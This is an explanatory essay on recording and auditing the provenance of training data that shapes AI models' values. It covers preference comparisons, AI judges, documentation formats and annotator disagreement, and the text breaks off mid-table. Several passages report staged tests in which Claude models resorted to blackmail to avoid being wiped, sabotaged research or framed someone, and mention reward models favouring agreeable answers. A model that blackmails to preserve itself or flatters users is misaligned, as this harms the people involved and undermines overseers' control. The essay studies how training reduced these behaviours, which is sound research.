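# Documenting and auditing the training data that shapes an AI model's values

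## What value-shaping data is and why its origin matters

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a program that predicts text. Its developer then trains it on examples and judgements until it answers questions, refuses some requests and has a recognisable manner. Value-shaping data is the training data that affects what a model favours, refuses or treats as good, whether or not anyone collected it for that purpose. Its provenance is where it came from, who made or judged it, under what instructions, and what the developer did to it afterwards.

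Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. They can include these principles in the model's instructions each time it is used, but to make the model follow them without being instructed, they have to train it on examples. People or other models have to produce those examples, and any assumptions made in producing them can end up in the model too.

### How a model gets its dispositions

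Training has two broad phases. In the first, pre-training, the developer cuts a vast amount of text into tokens (chunks often only a few characters long) and trains the model to predict what comes next, as Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explains in its policy on personal data. The text might include recipes, forum arguments and chapters of novels. By the end, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. It has also learned a good deal about how people and fictional robots behave, though nobody labelled the data as value-shaping. But it is not yet a good assistant. It may well follow a question with three more questions, because web pages often list questions together.

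Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, and most of the deliberate shaping of values happens there. The simplest training material is the demonstration, a prompt with an example answer that the model learns to imitate. The prompt might be "My landlord has kept my deposit, what can I do?", and the answer is the sort of reply the developer wants. The model learns from thousands of these how long its answers should be, how blunt to be, and when to refuse. If every demonstration about money ends with a suggestion to hire a lawyer, the model will probably learn to suggest that too, even though no rule requires it.

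A preference comparison records that a judge rated one answer to a prompt above another. For example, a contractor might see two answers to a question about whether a café's business plan is any good, and pick the one that points out that the rent exceeds the expected takings over the one that gushes. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the main reasons these comparisons work so well is that good answers are slow to write, while telling a good one from a bad one is much easier. Lambert warns that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

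A comparison also preserves very little of what the judge thought. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference, which training then reduced to a win or loss. Some comparisons involve no judge. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The poem that obeys the condition automatically becomes the winner.

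A stack of comparisons cannot score a new answer, so developers commonly use it to train a reward model, which gives any answer a number. Google did this for its Gemma models with a standard formula known as Bradley–Terry, as Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, found when surveying the public documentation of six model families. With r(A) and r(B) as the scores of two answers, the formula is:

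P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the judges' choices.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. So a limited set of human judgements ends up steering a great many answers that no person ever looked at, and the judges' quirks travel with them. Lambert lists several known ones, among them a taste for long answers, for certain formatting, and for answers that agree with the user. (Some developers skip the separate reward model for part of the work. Alibaba's Qwen 2 team also trained directly on stored pairs.)

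The judge can also be a model, and its judgements are then called AI feedback. Willison (2024) reproduces Anthropic's account of training Claude's character this way. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about its values, then produced several answers to each and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model (another name for a reward model). No person judged the individual answers, although staff chose the traits and adjusted them by hand. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the feedback behind today's leading models comes from people and how much from AI.

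Synthetic documents are an unusual kind of value-shaping data because they look like pre-training text. A model writes blog posts, podcast transcripts or short stories in which an AI behaves as the developer would like, and the developer trains on them as if they were web text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one of their tests, an AI system that a company is about to wipe finds emails about the responsible engineer's affair. Training on a large set of synthetic documents, with an emphasis on uplifting stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Because such a story contains no prompt or verdict, somebody who found one unlabelled in the training set could easily take it for ordinary fiction.

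### Written principles and the examples that teach them

A specification is a written statement of how a model should behave. If a developer writes nothing down, the training data is the only record of the intended values. Some models have been trained with hardly any specification. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons for an early assistant that they wanted to be helpful, honest and harmless. They gave their crowdworkers short guidelines with a few examples, but mostly let them interpret those words "as they see fit" (quoted in Chalkidis). They published about 160,000 of the resulting comparisons. The crowdworkers' choices together determined what "harmless" meant for that model, so anyone who wants to know has to read them.

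The best-known specifications of 2026 are far more elaborate. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January and treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the changes because models increasingly need judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

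OpenAI and Anthropic write for different readers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", names humans as its main audience, and deliberately omits the training recipe. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is written mainly for Claude. Claude then uses it to generate training data, which Anthropic describes as documents about the constitution, conversations where it might matter, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. In both cases, people or models still have to turn principles into examples, and the result depends on how they do it.

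Kutasov and colleagues describe one such conversion in unusual detail. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user faces a difficult choice. Claude drafted and revised a prompt for each one, and a model answered it with an extra instruction to follow the constitution. Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

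In one finished example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The answer does not name a figure, but suggests ways to speed up approval and leaves the decision to operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators. That is a defensible reading of a document that stresses human oversight, though another reader might have recommended 15% with safeguards.

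Small changes to the conversion had large effects. When the researchers used the same constitution but left out the final rewrite, the resulting model misbehaved in 19% of test runs, compared with 1% under the full procedure.

In an earlier attempt, the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always refused a tempting unethical shortcut, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethical obligations, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The summary "examples of the model refusing to misbehave" would describe both datasets. These are the developer's own tests of a 2025 model in three staged scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime), so the percentages may not carry over to other models. The tests are still good evidence that even a detailed specification does not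 determine what a model learns from the data written to teach it.

OpenAI acknowledges that training data can diverge from the text of the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere.

The accidental kind could arise in an example from OpenAI's Model Spec. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, a model that follows the Spec writes the plan, while one that violates it first questions whether the business is ethical. If the contractors who compare answers dislike the tobacco industry and keep choosing the moralising answer, the data would reward behaviour the Spec forbids, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn to score moralising answers higher.

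Missing data can do as much damage as bad data. Anthropic had used a constitution in training since 2023, yet models in its Claude 4 family, released in 2025, sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged tests. Kutasov and colleagues say this happened mostly because nearly all the relevant training data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

Examples matter most in hard cases, which published specifications do not always settle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers so overdetermined that they teach little about hard cases. If that is right, whoever writes or judges the training data will decide many of those cases in practice.

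Training a model on a narrow behaviour can also affect its broader values. Askell and colleagues worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, might generalise into the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it. They also allow that flawed values could come from a flawed specification, flawed training methods, or both. An auditor cannot tell which by reading the specification alone.

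### An invented assistant and four separate jobs

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 100,000 preference comparisons. Two hundred contractors judge 60,000 of them, and an AI judge, a model instructed to pick the better of two answers, handles the other 40,000. After release, users notice that the assistant responds to almost any mention of grief or loneliness by advising them to see a therapist.

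Every row in the training file has the same format, with a prompt, two answers and a choice, but the number of rows a bias affects depends on where it comes from. If one contractor favors answers that mention therapy, that preference affects about 300 rows, or 0.3% of the data. The same preference in the AI judge could affect 40%, and a careless sentence in the contractors' instructions could affect 60%. Each of these problems needs a different fix, but someone who knows only that the dataset holds 100,000 comparisons cannot tell them apart.

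The developer is responsible for recording the data's origins while they are still known. For each comparison, the record would include who or what judged it, which version of the instructions applied, which model wrote the two answers, and whether a filter later removed or altered anything. Much of this is hard to reconstruct once contractors have left and models have been retired.

Disclosing means showing some of the record to other people, and a developer can keep a record without disclosing it. The company in the example might keep a thorough log but publish only a single line about "human and AI feedback". Chalkidis found that most of the available detail about the six model families came from early papers, and that documentation for newer models concentrated on test scores and new abilities. This finding is about disclosure, because a survey of public documents cannot establish what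 the companies keep in their own files.

Auditing means checking whether 200 people really judged those 60,000 comparisons, or whether some of them pasted the answers into a chatbot and copied its choice. It also means checking whether the log leaves out any batches. An auditor can also study the comparisons themselves to see which values they reward, regardless of what the developer intended.

Attributing behaviour to data is a separate problem. The log may list all 100,000 comparisons correctly without showing which of them, if any, produced the advice about therapists. One crude test is to retrain the assistant without the 40,000 AI-judged comparisons and see whether the habit goes away. The experiments at Anthropic worked much like this, adding or removing whole datasets or steps. Tracing a habit to particular rows is harder.

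How much each of these jobs matters depends on who is asking. The developer mostly wants to fix problems, which takes a record good enough to repeat a training run and some idea of which data to change. When Anthropic decides how long to keep personal data, one factor it considers is the need to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". An auditor wants to know whether the developer's account is true and complete. A regulator wants to know whether the developer has met its legal duties and who is responsible for a failure. An accurate summary may be enough for this, if the regulator can demand the evidence behind it.

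Members of the public are unlikely to read 100,000 comparisons. It is more useful for them to know what the developer intended, so that they can tell whether a behaviour is, as OpenAI puts it, "a bug or a feature", and to know who made the choices. For half of the model families in his survey, Chalkidis found no explicit statement of who had chosen the objectives. Outside researchers would read the comparisons, but they often can't get complete data either. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

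## Choosing a format: datasheets, data statements and data cards

A developer that wants to document its preference comparisons can start from the standard lists of questions about datasets that researchers have published. The best known are datasheets, data statements and data cards. Their designers mostly had photographs and collected text such as tweets in mind, so all three fit preference data a little awkwardly.

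### The problem behind each format

The datasheet is the most general. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no equivalent, so people could easily train a model on a dataset that didn't suit their purpose. A datasheet has about fifty questions, in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset:

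- **Motivation:** why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it.
- **Composition:** what one entry is, how many there are, what errors they contain, and whether they include sensitive information.
- **Collection:** how and when the data came in, who did the work, what they earned and whether they consented.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators did to the raw data, and whether they kept it.
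- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it.
- **Distribution:** who can get it, and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while an awkward question can still change the plan. They also say that a datasheet does not track provenance or versions, or prove what a dataset contains. For the invented assistant, a datasheet could state that an AI judge decided 40,000 of the 100,000 comparisons, but nobody could use it to look up which ones.

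In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) had a narrower worry, that language technology would work for the people whose language it learned from and fail for everyone else. In one of their invented scenarios, a hospital in the American Midwest uses tweets to spot outbreaks of disease, then shares its system with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, where it performs terribly. After a lot of investigation, the developers find that a third-party component for recognising languages had learned only from carefully edited US and UK English, so it was discarding most of the relevant Abuja tweets as "not English". If the component had come with a description of whose English it had learned from, the staff in Abuja could have anticipated the problem.

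A data statement is mostly about people. It describes the speakers or writers, the variety of language they use, the setting, and the annotators who label the data. It gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of the annotators and of whoever wrote their guidelines. Any paper that uses the dataset then includes a summary of the statement in 60 to 100 words.

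One of Bender and Friedman's example data statements comes close to documenting values. It describes about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. Some labels came from 1,065 crowdworkers, and the statement describes them only by approximate location. Others came from 16 experts, 13 women and 3 men, whom the researchers recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. Anyone training a moderation system on those labels would want to know why the researchers chose these experts, but the standard list of demographic details would not have included the reason. The statement includes it because the researchers were studying whether the annotators' outlook affected the labels.

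The current version of the format also covers labels that software produces. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, ask for demographic information about the training data behind any automatic annotator, "to the extent possible". For the invented assistant's AI judge, this would mean describing the people who wrote and rated the judge's own training data. The developer probably can't do this if it rents the judge from another company. The guide asks for such gaps to be stated explicitly, and "unknown" would be a useful answer here because the gap affects 40% of the comparisons.

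They also recommend reporting demographics for the dataset as a whole, to protect the annotators' privacy. Aggregate figures make sense for a public document, but they would not help the developer find the one contractor who keeps favouring answers about therapy. The developer therefore also needs a private record for each contractor.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a format developed at Google over two years of work with 12 teams on 22 cards. The format is meant to address a complaint from study participants that transparency documents were themselves opaque, because they were dense, technical and written for people who already knew the background. The template covers 31 themes and breaks each one into questions at three or more levels of detail.

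The top level of a card for the invented assistant would list "people and a model" as the judges of the comparisons. The next level would add that 200 contractors judged 60,000 pairs and a model judged 40,000. The most detailed level would explain why the developer gave those 40,000 to a model and how that might affect the assistant. A lawyer could stop after the first answer, while an engineer investigating the therapy habit would want the last. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the most detailed questions were the hardest to answer, because people had to explain decisions they had never put into words. Those answers also helped teams assess risks and plan for them.

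For a single dataset that a developer means to release, a datasheet is the sensible default because it covers the most ground. A data statement better describes who the annotators were. Data cards are most useful in a company whose reviewers need to compare many datasets. A developer can also combine the formats, for instance by adding the annotator section of a data statement to a datasheet and putting a one-line answer before each long one. The developer would still need a machine-readable log of the individual rows.

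### A datasheet for Anthropic's red-team data

Anthropic published a completed datasheet for the dataset released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The dataset contains 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to make an AI assistant misbehave. It is in the same public repository as the comparisons from Anthropic's early helpful and harmless assistant. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic then trained a preference model on choices from these sessions.

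The datasheet answers the plain factual questions well. Anthropic collected the data between November 2021 and June 2022 through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two platforms for hiring people online. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned at least $20 an hour. The datasheet quotes the instruction to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and describes the ethical review as informal and internal. It also reports that Anthropic removed every conversation in which a filter detected personal details such as phone numbers, but that some of these details may remain.

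Other answers are less satisfactory:

| Datasheet question | Anthropic's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Could participants withdraw their consent later? | They had several ways to contact the research team | Any procedure for withdrawing |
| Did the creators save the raw data? | Yes | The link or access point that the question also requests |
| Has anyone used the dataset already? | No | The preference model trained on choices from these sessions |
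| Could anything about the data or its collection affect future uses? | It contains offensive and harmful material | The effect of always choosing the worse answer |

Anthropic may have answered "No" about earlier use because it counted the conversations and the choices between answers as separate datasets. The body of the same paper describes the preference model, but an auditor who relied on the datasheet would miss the most important use of the data, which was to train that model.

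The omission in the last row could mislead a developer who plans to train on the red-team data. Bai, Jones and colleagues had already explained the problem in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Workers always picked the worse answer, so the conversations moved towards harm, which Bai and colleagues believed made it difficult to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers pick the better answer instead. The developer needs that warning but has to find it in a different paper.

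### Questions about values

Even perfect answers to the datasheet questions would have left out a good deal about values. For example, Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective, and let the workers decide what counted. How they judged harm affects a model trained on their choices more than licences or hosting do, but no datasheet question is specifically about it. The closest is a request to describe any label attached to the data.

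Data cards do better here, because one of their 31 themes covers instructions to labellers and policies on agreement between raters. But instructions do not always contain the standard that labellers apply. Bai and colleagues' workers mostly relied on their own intuitions, so even a card that reproduced the instructions perfectly would not show what those intuitions were.

Bai and colleagues found that their roughly 20 most prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers later judged a sample of around 320 comparisons and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would have given 50%, so the two groups evidently had rather different ideas of what made an answer better.

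It is also hard to find out who made the decisions. A datasheet names the team that created the dataset, and a data statement describes the people who wrote the guidelines. Neither format has a question about who had the authority to set the standard or settle disputes about it. For the early Anthropic data, a patient reader can work out that the researchers chose to leave the standard to the workers. This would be much harder to work out in a company with separate policy, research and contracting teams.

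All three formats have room to describe groups of people who are missing or under-represented, but a judgement can fail to reach the model even when the person who made it is still in the dataset. Bai and colleagues dropped any comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, which removed most cases where two answers seemed about equally good. They chose which prolific workers to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. On Mechanical Turk, they invited only US-based workers.

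These were reasonable ways to get usable data on a budget, and they also helped determine whose idea of a good answer the model would learn. A conscientious author could mention them under "cleaning" or "sampling", but the questions in those sections do not prompt authors to explain which views were left out.

Suppose the contractors' instructions for the invented assistant include the sentence "prefer the answer a responsible professional would give". That sentence could well be the source of the therapy habit, but the developer could answer every question in a datasheet truthfully without quoting it. The developer would have to add its own questions about the exact wording of the standard, who approved it, and what happened to comparisons on which the judges disagreed.

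### What developers choose to publish

Voluntary documentation has been patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model. The analysis found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, which documents a model as a data card documents a dataset. The cards varied widely in structure and content, and often did not follow established guidelines. The analysis predates 2025 and covers models rather than datasets, so it is weak evidence about how the leading companies document their preference data today.

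The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 is more relevant. In it, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI companies on a long list of indicators, each worth one point if the company has disclosed enough. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which mostly concerns Claude 4, gives Anthropic 3 points on the first 18 indicators, all about training data. Anthropic earned them for disclosing its general methods of acquiring data, the details of its web crawler, and the notice it gives users whose conversations it may train on.

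Anthropic scored zero on the indicators covering its instructions to people who produce data, the treatment of those workers, and the sources and purposes of its synthetic data. For 11 of the 15 indicators it missed, the company said the information was proprietary.

The points were not especially hard to earn. A sample answer on the purpose of synthetic data is a single sentence explaining that one model writes training examples and another writes answers for people to choose between. A company can earn the point on working conditions by admitting that it doesn't know what they are. Anthropic published wellbeing standards for crowdworkers but missed that point because it did not disclose their pay.

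The assessors knew that Anthropic had published detailed instructions in its earlier research, but gave no credit because they could not tell whether the company still used them. Old documentation is of little use to someone examining a new model unless it is dated and says clearly which models it covers.

Anthropic had completed a full datasheet three years earlier, so it is unlikely to have lacked a suitable format. It says it withholds the information because of competition. Chalkidis found a similar decline in detail across several companies. Both that survey and the index measure only disclosure.

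### Avoiding a box-ticking exercise

Sceptics suspect that people fill in these documents mainly to be done with them, and the designers of the formats have often seen this happen. At Google, Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams copied finished cards from similar datasets, errors included. Teams also deleted sections that seemed irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. Gebru and colleagues noticed that product teams at two large American technology companies tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so Gebru's group removed the section and spread the relevant questions among the others.

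Making documentation compulsory might discourage researchers from building new datasets. Bender and Friedman imagine a conference that requires a data statement with every paper, where researchers stop building datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. This is only a thought experiment, but it leads them to recommend wide voluntary use before anyone sets a standard.

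Filling in a card can also improve a dataset. One Google team had drawn 100,000 boxes around people in photographs and labelled each one with the person's apparent gender and age. Reviewers of the card saw that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown" and could not tell whether that was acceptable. So many were unknown because 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image, which was too little to guess an age from. The team then added a section about box sizes. Another team spent about 20 hours on the card for a set of biographies, and in doing so agreed on a definition of gender, which it had previously left vague.

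This evidence comes from the format's designers, working inside their own company. It shows that teams found the cards useful, but not that the cards led to better models.

Both teams started their cards after finishing the dataset, and Pushkarna and colleagues report that this made the job feel like much more work. With preference data, a developer who starts this late may discover that a definition is vague only after paying for 60,000 judgements based on it. Gebru and colleagues concluded that teams will probably write datasheets only if the task fits into the way they already work.

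Review also helps if the reviewers know what to look for. Google's first reviewers made comments that were too vague for teams to act on. The reviewers did better with a rubric that had them rate each card on five dimensions, such as accountability and risk, give evidence for the rating, and suggest an improvement. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend a mock interview, in which someone from outside the project asks a team member each question and can follow up, which would probably expose copied answers.

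The designers disagree about automating documentation. Gebru and colleagues oppose it because much of a datasheet's value comes from making its writers think. Pushkarna and colleagues would let software fill in statistics, which it can do more accurately than people. Their readers, however, objected strongly to automating answers that involved assumptions or reasons.

For preference data, it seems right to have software count how many comparisons an AI judge decided, and to have a person explain why the team used an AI judge. A language model can now write a plausible explanation in seconds, so a reviewer should ask to see the emails or meeting notes from when the team made that decision.

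## Recording who judged the answers and under what instructions

A developer can fill many of the gaps in a datasheet with *CrowdWorkSheets*, a list of questions for anyone who hires people to label data. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), who wrote it, objected to treating annotators as interchangeable. The questions cover the process from writing the task to releasing the labels. To answer them, developers have to reproduce the exact instructions, explain how they chose the wording and how individual judgements became final labels, and name any perspectives they sought out or excluded. The list has no questions about AI judges, or about which version of the instructions applied on a given day, so a developer in 2026 has to add those.

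### The people who judged

OpenAI gave a fairly full early account of its judges in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. All had done well on a test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how reliably they spotted harmful answers.

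OpenAI also checked whether its reward models had merely learned these people's quirks. It split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested how well they predicted the fifth group's choices. The models were right 69.6% of the time for the new group, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training data. The small gap suggests that the models had not just learned individual quirks. But the experiment could not detect a preference that all the contractors shared, which they might have because they had all passed the same test.

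Chalkidis found that developers mostly explain what they had annotators do, but disclose little about how the annotators were chosen and trained. A developer may not know, because it often buys judgements from a vendor, which may pass the work to a subcontractor. The record should therefore name the company that employed each judge, and the developer needs to require that information in its contract with the vendor.

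The record should also include pay and working conditions, because they can affect the judgements. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. They also describe workers who try to guess what the client would say when a task is ambiguous. In the invented case, contractors who lose money for "wrong" answers might choose the response that mentions a therapist only because they think a cautious company would want it.

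Meta published much more about its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates of both rounds of collection, the full instructions, and the pay, which ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. It also reports problems with recruitment. The researchers wanted equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men, so a record of the recruitment targets alone would have misdescribed the group. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

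When a developer removes annotators for failing a quality check, the record should include the check itself. Meta removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks. One check gave them several answers to a request such as a school science essay. Only one answer was an essay, and the others were about things like a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who fails that check isn't paying attention. In an imaginary case study by Díaz and colleagues, a developer excludes anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic, which selects people by their opinions. Both developers could truthfully write that they had removed annotators who failed a quality check.

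The judges' backgrounds can change which model ranks first. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate their answers. When they counted only participants in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the ranking. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, since rankings based on 100 people varied a good deal from sample to sample.

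Kirk and colleagues also simulated having a panel of 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US data, a panel of men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those a representative panel chose. No panel could please everyone, because even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was one of the four or so on offer.

Whereas that simulation chose between finished models, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained new ones in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven fairly small models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives'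 raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, so the experiment is evidence that training on different groups' ratings produces different behaviour, but it can't show whose ratings are better.

### The instructions and the question

An auditor can't interpret a disagreement between annotators without knowing their instructions. Meta told its annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", so two of them could disagree without either making a mistake. If Meta had told them to apply a written policy instead, a disagreement would probably mean that one of them had made a mistake.

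Instructions also change during a project. Lambert describes contracts in which judgements arrive in weekly batches, with the first weeks spent on calibration. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors could ask questions in a shared chat room, and answers to such questions are also instructions. If a contractor asks whether an answer to a grieving user has to mention therapy, and a manager replies "better safe than sorry", everyone who reads that may start choosing differently. The developer should save these messages with their dates.

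Suppose the invented developer added the sentence "prefer the answer a responsible professional would give" after the first 20,000 of its 60,000 human judgements. In comparisons that offered a therapy answer, contractors chose it 45% of the time before the change and 70% afterwards. If the developer had recorded the guideline version with each judgement, it could see this rise, and the new sentence would be an obvious possible cause. Without those records, it would see only an average of about 62%, assuming such comparisons were spread evenly through the project.

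An auditor also needs to know which instructions applied to training and which to testing. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI gave priority to helpfulness when it conflicted with avoiding harm, but in the final evaluations it told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An auditor who read only the evaluation instructions would get the training priorities backwards.

Small changes in a question's wording can also affect what a model learns from the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the wording. One version encouraged people to judge a stretch of an agent's behaviour by the rewards it collected, another encouraged them to judge it by how far it fell short of the best possible decisions, and a control version did not steer them. Preference models learned from the steered answers led to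 near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control answers. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because people were judging an agent at a simple task.

Asking for the worse answer may not be equivalent to asking for the better one. This matters for data such as Anthropic's red-team conversations, where workers picked the more harmful answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), researchers had ten reward models score individual tokens as the "best" or the "worst" response. The "worst" scores were not an exact reversal of the "best" scores. The researchers suspect that always asking people for the better answer makes reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers. However, they changed the question only for the models, not for human raters.

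The record should also include the rejected answers, because a judge can choose only among the answers it is given. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge pick the answer with the most traditional values from each set of four, then trained a small Llama model on the choices. When the four answers were ordinary samples from one model, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's only 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers requested four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 81%.

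### Measuring and settling disagreements

A developer can measure agreement among annotators only if several of them judge the same comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's early helpful and harmless data had one annotator per prompt, while 2,582 of the prompts in Community Alignment had at least ten.

Suppose the hypothetical developer gives the same 20 comparisons to five contractors. In each comparison, one answer recommends a therapist and the other does not.

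| User's situation | Comparisons | Contractors choosing the therapy answer | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of self-harm | 8 | 5 of 5 | Therapy |
| A death in the family | 6 | 3 of 5 | Therapy |
| Lonely after moving to a new city | 6 | 0 of 5 | No therapy |

Raw agreement is how often two contractors make the same choice. Five people form ten pairs, and all ten pairs agree on the 14 unanimous comparisons. On each of the other six, the three people who chose therapy form three agreeing pairs and the two who did not form one more, which makes four. That gives:

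Raw agreement = (14 × 10 + 6 × 4) / (20 × 10) = 82%

Some of that agreement could be luck. The contractors chose the therapy answer in 58 of their 100 judgements, so two judgements picked at random would match 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.82 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, their kappa was about 0.45, so 0.63 looks respectable by comparison.

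Suppose the same two contractors dissented on all six comparisons about a death. Both have lost a parent, and they think it cold to send a newly bereaved person straight to a therapist. The figures would still be 82% and 0.63 if a different pair had dissented each time through carelessness. The developer can tell consistent disagreement from carelessness only by keeping each contractor's individual choices under a stable identifier.

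Majority voting discards that information, so the six labels about a death look exactly like the eight about self-harm. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference gives the therapy answer a lead of about 0.4 points. The majority labels look like a 100% preference, which no finite lead can produce, so training keeps widening the lead until something else stops it.

If the individual ratings were kept, the therapy answer would still lead the one the minority preferred. But its lead of 0.4 is small enough that other qualities, such as warmth, could outweigh it.

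Ali and colleagues tested several ways of settling disagreements between raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority voting and 0.039 for using only unanimous ratings. The gap between the first two methods was more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it left more ratings to train on. But averaging, which leaves one rating per answer just as majority voting does, reduced toxicity by 0.229, so the number of ratings is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

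Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's choices and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot responded safely. Others thought it was unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, a question the instructions did not clearly settle.

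Judgements also differed between groups of annotators. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators judged this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe. Better annotator training and clearer instructions can resolve some disagreements, but neither would settle this one. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts, and the record should include who decided and why.

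Some ratings may not reflect a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that people often answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend repeating some items in later sessions and rewording others.

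I expect the two bereaved contractors would pass such a test, while careless ones would probably fail it. But the test would miss differences in how annotators interpret the same word. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent.

### Records of AI judges

Most of what a developer records about a contractor has a counterpart for an AI judge:

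| What to record | Contractor | AI judge |
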